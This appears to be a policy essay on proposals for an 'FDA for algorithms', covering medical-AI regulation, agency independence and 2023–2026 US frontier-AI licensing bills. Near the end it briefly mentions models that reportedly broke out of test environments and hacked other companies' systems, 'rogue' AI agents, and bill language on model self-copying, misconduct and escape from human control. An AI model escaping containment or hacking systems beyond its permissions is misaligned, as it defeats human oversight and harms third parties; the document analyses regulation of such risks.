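With the plan, the company doesn't have to start its evidence again for every update, but the plan covers only changes that the company thought of in advance. Kim also doubts that it suits trained models, given how much the retrained versions of BERT differed. A good final test would catch a version that had become worse, but the FDA has no explicit standards for such tests. Kim cites a review in which more than half of the studies behind authorized AI devices did not report their sample size.

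The legal scholar Nicholson Price argued for flexibility in *Regulating Black-Box Medicine* (2017), published the same year as Tutt's article. He feared that the FDA's traditional review was too rigid and would block algorithms that improve with new data. He proposed a lighter, more adaptive review, but developers would have to disclose information about their algorithms so that hospitals, insurers and doctors could evaluate them in use.

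Nine years later, Kim thinks nearly the opposite, that the FDA has shifted too far from testing before sale to monitoring afterward, and that it monitors poorly. The agency itself warns against using its main database of device problems to work out how often they happen. Price's proposal depended on outsiders getting enough information to find the faults that a lighter review would miss. The FDA has provided much of the flexibility he wanted but too little of that information, so Kim's evidence doesn't refute him.

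The FDA also tried judging companies instead of products. In a pilot program, it chose nine companies with good records on quality and safety and gave their software a faster review. Some senators objected that the program exceeded the agency's powers, and by the end the FDA agreed that it would need new legislation.

Software that serves many purposes is harder to fit into this system. None of the authorized devices used generative AI as of September 2026, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). In August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how to regulate such devices. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, under the paper's approach their risk would be assessed by how independently they act and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be.

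The Congressional Research Service mentions a suggestion to regulate generative AI in medicine more like a health care provider than a product. Doctors also handle many kinds of problems and keep learning after they qualify.

Kim considers moving medical AI to the FDA's drug center, which has experience with products that nobody can fully explain but little expertise in software. He prefers creating a new center within the FDA. Kim cites Tutt's article and says he wants to extend its thesis to an FDA for algorithms "for the FDA."

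### One agency, fifty states or many regulators

Kim's center would deal only with medicine, whereas Tutt wants one federal agency with authority over algorithms in every kind of product. He first has to explain why the states should not regulate algorithms instead. He concedes that states can experiment and that federal agencies tend to pursue a narrow mission without regard to side effects, react to whatever is in the news, and treat similar risks differently. This list of faults comes from Stephen Breyer's 1993 book on risk regulation, and Tutt replies that Breyer's own remedy was to give agencies more expertise and more protection from politics.

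Tutt adds that software crosses state lines, so state regulation would probably produce a patchwork of safety standards that discouraged innovation. This argument is convincing for a car that drives from Ohio to Indiana, but less so for a hiring program, because an employer can follow each state's rules in that state, as employers already do with wages. A mistake in a national standard also affects the whole country, and no state would have a different rule to compare it with.

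The arguments for one federal agency and for many are more evenly balanced. Tutt argues that the same learning algorithm might one day drive a car and fly an airplane, and that separate regulators would each have to learn the same lessons. He also argues that one agency could recruit the best experts more easily. Thierer and Chilson accept that AI has a common core of technical knowledge. But they say that deciding whether a use of AI needs regulation takes knowledge of the field, such as transport, policing or music, and that existing agencies already have this knowledge. They think an agency for all uses of AI would become a "shadow legislator."

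The FDA's experience gives some support to both sides of the debate over a single algorithm agency. Evaluating stroke-detection software takes people who understand strokes, and a general algorithm agency would have to hire or borrow them. The FDA has that expertise but still puts deep-learning software in categories it created for much simpler products, the kind of mistake that specialists in algorithms might prevent.

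Tutt's argument from consistency needs more support than he gives it. He objects that separate agencies could regulate the same algorithm differently in a car and in a drone. But a car whose software fails can often stop at the roadside, while a drone may fall on someone, so different rules could be correct.

Tutt's argument is stronger on the gaps in existing regulation. Some agencies have authority over only a small share of algorithms and little interest in them, much as Bar-Gill and Warren found with consumer credit. Thierer and Chilson answer that federal regulators can already recall unsafe products and punish deceptive practices. But those powers mostly apply after a product is on sale, so they do not replace the premarket review Tutt wanted.

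Thierer and Chilson also expect regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees. Established AI companies would help write the first rules and could use them to burden smaller rivals. Tutt admits the risk but thinks dividing authority would more likely lead to "incoherence and inaction." He also says state legislatures are no harder to capture, and quotes an argument that two agencies with shared responsibility are harder to capture than one. That argument supports keeping the existing regulators. The risk would also depend on the agency's scope. A few AI developers could fairly easily dominate an agency that dealt only with them, but would find it harder to dominate one that also oversaw carmakers, banks and hospitals, which would often want different things from it.

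Tutt leaves the agency's relation to other regulators unclear. He says at one point that it could be valuable even if other regulators kept primary authority over particular technologies, but later says it must have "ultimate authority" over algorithmic safety in every product. Most of Thierer and Chilson's objections apply to the second version. In the first, the new agency could be little more than a team of experts that helps the FDA and the road safety agency.

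In *Administering Artificial Intelligence*, Solow-Niederman (2020) agrees with Tutt that regulating sector by sector reaches its limits, but she also finds an "FDA for algorithms" to be "of limited utility." She argues that AI's speed, complexity and unpredictability strain the usual methods of administrative law, and that private companies have more money and expertise than the government. She would therefore govern data, which developers need before they can build AI systems.

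This could work well for hiring software, since biased training data is one of the main suspected causes when such a program prefers men. It would do little about Giraffe, the chess program that learned by playing against itself, or other systems whose developers can generate their own training data. Regulators would also need technical experts to judge whether a data set was acceptable, so the shortage of expertise that is a problem for Tutt's agency would be a problem for her plan too.

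### Whether the agency could be independent

Tutt left open whether a commission or a single director should run his agency, but he thought the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau looked like "a good fit" as a model. Its single director could act quickly, and the president could not dismiss that director at will. The bureau could also write rules, enforce them, decide cases before its own judges and go to court without relying on the Justice Department.

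In 2016 a panel of federal appeals judges ruled the director's protection from dismissal unconstitutional. Tutt noted that if the ruling stood, an independent agency would need to be led by a commission, as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is. The full appeals court reversed the panel in 2018, but the Supreme Court struck down the protection in *Seila Law* (2020). The bureau survived, but the president could now dismiss its director for any reason.

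Tutt's fallback is no longer available either. President Trump dismissed two FTC commissioners in March 2025 without giving any of the reasons the law required, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the commissioners' protection from removal without cause was unconstitutional and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld it. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, who must be able to remove those who use it on his behalf. It counted making binding rules, deciding cases in-house and suing in federal court as executive power. Tutt wanted his agency to have all three powers, and the power to forbid a sale would almost certainly count as executive too.

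On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld the protection of the Federal Reserve's governors because of that institution's "distinct historical tradition." A new agency for algorithms would have no such tradition.

Congress still has other ways to limit a president's influence. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests that Congress could require a minimum number of commissioners to be present, or a supermajority that includes a vote from the minority party. These rules can slow an agency down or stop it from acting. That would be especially harmful where companies need permission to sell, because a commission without enough members could not approve anything.

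The FDA has never had this kind of independence. It is part of a cabinet department, and the president can dismiss its commissioner, yet it kept thalidomide off the market. An approval agency can therefore do good work without formal protection from the White House. But Tutt relied on that protection to answer the standard complaints about federal agencies, and a president who can dismiss the people deciding which algorithms may be sold could use that power to reward friendly companies and punish others.

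The Supreme Court left open the possibility of protecting officials who exercise no executive power from removal. Congress might therefore create an independent body that only studied algorithms and published its findings, like the advisory robotics commission that Ryan Calo proposed in 2014, but that body could not keep a dangerous algorithm off the market.

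## Later proposals for an AI agency

Since 2017, scholars, executives and members of Congress have proposed agencies to oversee AI, and many have used the FDA as their model. The AI Now Institute, a research group that is often critical of large technology companies, dates the idea to 2017. Its report *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) lists people who have discussed an "FDA for AI" and quotes Tutt first. The list is chronological, so his place at the top shows that he was early but not that the others had read him. His only entry is the original article, and all the later advocacy on the list came from other people.

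### How far Tutt's influence can be traced

The firmest evidence of the paper's influence is its citation by scholars. Otjacques reprinted Tutt's five-type scale in 2017, Solow-Niederman challenged his proposal in 2020, and Kim set out in 2026 to apply it within the FDA itself.

The phrase "FDA for algorithms" is weaker evidence of Tutt's influence. The British mathematician Hannah Fry defended the idea in Nautilus' *We Need an FDA For Algorithms*, an interview about her 2018 book *Hello World*. She compared the sale of algorithms to the days when anyone could bottle colored liquid and call it medicine. Like Tutt, she thought the public lacked the expertise to judge such products. She wanted a regulator that would protect companies' intellectual property while checking that the benefits outweighed the harms. But she doesn't mention Tutt in the interview, and the interviewer used the phrase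 before she did. The phrase also need not have come from Tutt, since Posner and Weyl had already called for "an FDA for financial innovation," which anyone could have adapted.

Olaf Groth, Mark Nitzberg and Stuart Russell made a similar case in *AI Algorithms Need FDA-Style Drug Trials* (2019). In the passage the AI Now Institute quotes, they ask for an agency with the FDA's authority and a staff that includes psychologists and sociologists as well as programmers. The agency would examine some code closely and leave other code alone, much as the FDA is stricter with drugs than with dietary supplements. Tutt also wanted some algorithms to be scrutinized more than others, but the passage does not name him, and two proposals modeled on the FDA would naturally be similar.

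By 2023, "FDA for algorithms" had become a common label. Thierer and Chilson used it in the title of their attack on AI licensing and attributed the idea to "some policymakers."

### What AI Now concluded about the FDA

The AI Now Institute called an "FDA for AI" a "blunt metaphor" and asked which of the FDA's methods would work at which stage of AI development. It took no position on whether the United States needs a new agency.

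The institute mainly concluded that FDA-style review suits finished applications better than foundation models, the general-purpose models that companies adapt to many uses. A hiring program, for example, has a single purpose, so a reviewer can test how well and how fairly it works. Nobody can list in advance all the harms a foundation model might cause, so the institute suggested looking to financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system. This conclusion supports Tutt's decision to have his agency approve algorithms for an intended use. It weakens the case of the politicians who later wanted to license general-purpose models, although a regulator could still test those models for a few named dangers, such as help with building weapons.

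The institute also thought approval before sale could be the strongest form of control. A company that can't sell its product until the regulator is satisfied has a strong reason to cooperate, whereas a rich technology company can treat fines as a business expense. The FDA can monitor a drug and seek a recall once it is on sale, but the institute found the agency's record at that stage much weaker.

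The institute's argument about information was more original. Before the FDA required evidence, drug companies had little reason to learn how their products worked, and much of today's knowledge about drugs exists because companies needed it to get approval. Tutt had cited the opacity of algorithms as a reason for trials. The institute's account of drug regulation suggests that an approval requirement might also make algorithms less opaque, because companies would have to study them. The precedent is limited, since a trial can show that a drug works without explaining why.

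The institute complained that AI policy concentrates on safety and neglects whether products work at all. Tutt's test, "safe and effective", covers both. But his test needs a distinction the institute also makes, between the "users" who buy an AI system and the "subjects" it is used on. An employer may find a hiring program very effective because it cuts the cost of reading applications, even if it rejects good applicants arbitrarily.

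Two features of drug regulation would be hard or unwise to copy. Doctors can decline to prescribe an approved drug and insurers can decline to pay for it, which provides a second check when the FDA makes a mistake, but AI has few equivalents. The FDA also relies on fees from the companies it reviews and must regularly submit its budgets to them, which the institute thinks gives the industry leverage. An algorithm agency funded the same way would be more exposed to the regulatory capture that Tutt's critics feared.

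### Licensing proposals from 2023 to 2025

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called for an AI agency when he testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in May 2023. As the AI Now Institute quotes him, he wanted the agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and to revoke the licenses of companies that broke safety standards. A model would have to pass specific tests before release, such as one for whether it could copy itself, and independent experts would audit the results.

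Tutt proposed approving products for particular uses, while Altman wanted to license the development of powerful models. Under Altman's plan, a simple hiring program would need no license, however unfair it was, but a very capable model would need one even if its developer meant to use it only to recommend films. Altman did not mention the FDA in that passage, and his proposal at most resembles Tutt's.

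In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues suggested a similar system, in which developers would need a license to deploy a frontier model widely and possibly to develop one. They cited drug manufacturing, air travel, power generation and banking as precedents. They also cited a January 2022 poll in which 52 percent of respondents supported having a regulator approve certain AI systems in advance, as the FDA does with drugs.

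In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for legislation that would have created an independent oversight body to license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models and of models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To keep a license, a developer would have needed programs for managing risk, testing models before release and reporting incidents. The framework was closer to Tutt's proposal than Altman's plan was, because it covered high-risk uses as well as powerful models and would have made the regulator independent.

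Neither proposal became law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes a sharp political shift afterwards. The federal government came to worry more about overregulation and opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI. Meanwhile, state legislators were converging on a milder requirement that developers write and publish their own safety frameworks.

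Hawley and Blumenthal tried again in September 2025 with the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would create a testing program in the Department of Energy. According to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), developers could not put an advanced system on the market until it met the program's safety criteria. Testers would try to make models misbehave, and outside evaluators could take part.

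The bill leaves the decision on permanent oversight for later. Within 360 days, Congress would receive a detailed recommendation for federal oversight, which could include licensing or a new agency, according to *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of AI that exceeds human intelligence. Tutt wanted to create the agency first and let it work out the standards, whereas the senators would first collect test results and use them to decide what kind of regulator to create. Their approach partly answers the objection that an early regulator does not know what to look for.

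### The White House in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates a "remarkable shift" in the policy debate to that announcement. Trump administration officials had spent months dismissing the security risks of AI and trying to preempt state safety laws. In May, Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said that models should be proven safe "just like an FDA drug." Tutt made the same comparison, but the timing suggests that Mythos prompted Hassett's remark.

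President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI at the start of June. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, described it as asking developers to voluntarily submit models for a 30-day review. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement.

Within days the administration was controlling releases anyway. When Anthropic expanded access to Mythos and to Fable, a version with more safeguards, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from both models. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026), an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, reports that Anthropic shut the models down for everyone because the rule was so hard to enforce. Anthropic said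 it had tested the model with government officials and received assurances that it was safe. The government cited verbal evidence and published no expert evaluation. The company then negotiated privately to have the controls lifted, and Fable returned in July with tighter limits on what it would do.

The government treated OpenAI similarly, but without a formal order. At the government's request, the company released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, says this made government approval a formal step in releasing frontier models. An October analysis in Lawfare called the result a "de facto" licensing system.

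The White House thus had the strongest power Tutt wanted for his agency, but not the published standards he thought should go with it. Under his driving standard, a carmaker would know how many fatal accidents were too many, but Anthropic and OpenAI had no published standard for what made a model too dangerous to release or what would make it safe enough.

### Approval as a political weapon

Londoño argues that any power to approve models invites political retaliation, because officials could hold back the products of companies they dislike. He says the FDA has sometimes done this by ordering extra reviews of drugs for political reasons. He thinks the danger is greater with AI because people use it to write and make images, so a government that controls the models gains some control over speech.

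The best reply to Londoño comes from his own account. The government restricted Anthropic's models when no approval agency existed, so refusing to create one does not remove the government's power to restrict models. Londoño concedes that even an FDA-style system set up by Congress would have to give public reasons and allow appeals, and he considers the White House's informal system worse in some ways. He still opposes FDA-style approval but wants Congress to write down what the executive branch may and may not do.

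The July version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made a new one. The company could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Congress would receive a copy of every order.

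The July version would make such orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, but an administration could avoid these safeguards by giving another reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival.

Courts would protect companies less well under a licensing law than under emergency orders. To issue an emergency order, the government has to act and then defend what it did. When a company needs permission to release a model, an official can punish it by delaying, and there may be no decision for a court to review. In a field where developers release new models every few months, a six-month delay could be as damaging as a refusal. A licensing law would need a firm deadline for decisions and a way to enforce it. Tutt hoped to protect his agency's decisions by making it independent, but since *Trump v. Slaughter* the president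 can dismiss whoever makes them.

### The bills before Congress in December 2026

Three bills to regulate frontier models had been introduced or drafted by December 4. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, and Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer had released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the three in *The strongest AI bills yet*, written for the newsletter Transformer.

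In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a fourth bill with a different aim, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and create a cabinet department to police the industry, Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

| Proposal | New regulator | Independent of the president | What triggers review | Approval before release | State law |
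|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutt (2017) | One agency for all algorithms | Yes | How opaque and dangerous an algorithm is | Yes, for the most complex and dangerous | Tutt preferred federal rules to a state patchwork |
| MONITOR Act | In the Commerce Department | No | Release of an advanced model | Yes, by license | Stronger state laws stand |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | In the Commerce Department | No | Training with more than 10^26 operations (July version) | No, but the government can block dangerous models | Stronger state laws stand |
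| SAFE AI Act, draft | In the Commerce Department | No | Deployment of a frontier model, even inside the company | Models must meet federal standards, and the secretary can block release | Stronger state laws stand |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A cabinet department | No | Work toward superintelligence | None, because the ban is permanent | The federal ban would apply in every state |

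The MONITOR Act is the closest of these to Tutt's premarket approval. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. They consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three regulatory bills, partly because government evaluators would test models inside AI companies. The other two bills rely on independent verification organizations. In the July version of FRONTIER, the government would license these organizations but each of the largest developers would hire its own, which could give the evaluators a reason to please the developer that hired them. The bill's drafters evidently saw this problem, since the summary from Rep. Trahan's office lists an annual federal report on whether the evaluators remain independent of the industry.

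All three bills put the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose main job is to promote American business. Tutt would have objected to that. Even after *Slaughter*, Congress could have proposed a bipartisan commission, which would have been harder for one administration to control.

The bills also cover much less than Tutt's agency would have. In the July version of FRONTIER, a catastrophic risk means a material risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with certain weapons, serious misconduct by the model itself, or escape from human control. A biased hiring program would not qualify, no matter how many applicants it rejected. A trading program that wiped out investors' savings would not qualify either, because those losses are not property damage in the usual sense and the program would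 probably be far too small to meet the computing threshold.

Salvador proposed the same threshold in *Certified Safe*. It will go out of date in the same way, but the July summary mentions only a power to raise it.

In other ways the bills would go further than Tutt's proposal. His agency would act mainly when a company wanted to sell an algorithm or when someone used it. The SAFE AI Act would require testing before a developer used a model internally, which matters if the model could do damage from inside the company. It would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, limit how quickly a developer's models gain new abilities and require humans to oversee their development. Hashim and colleagues point out that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Tutt's scale has a category for algorithms that improve themselves, but he proposed no comparable limit on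 building them.

The SAFE AI Act would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. By then several generations of models could be on the market.

Congress changed direction most sharply in 2026 on state law. In June, Obernolte and Trahan released a draft that would have preempted state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety but thought its preemption of state laws would make it do more harm than good. The July version of FRONTIER was narrower. It was aimed at laws such as California's SB 53 and would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports.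 The revised bill would not preempt stronger state laws. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor, although Trahan says they are still talking. Rep. Sara Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

Tutt's argument against a patchwork of state rules is stronger for frontier models than for hiring programs, because a developer can't easily train a different frontier model for each state. It would probably train one model to meet the strictest state's rules, so one state legislature could set the standard for the whole country. The sponsors seem willing to accept this, perhaps because Congress has passed none of these bills and the state laws already exist.

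The sponsors also cite recent events as reasons for their bills. Beyer cites AI incidents and expert warnings, and Jacobs cites models that broke out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, points to "rogue" AI agents and to Congress's failure to regulate social media. The sponsors don't mention Tutt, but legislators seldom credit law review articles, so this is only weak evidence that he didn't influence them. Still, these events would explain the bills even if he had never written his article.
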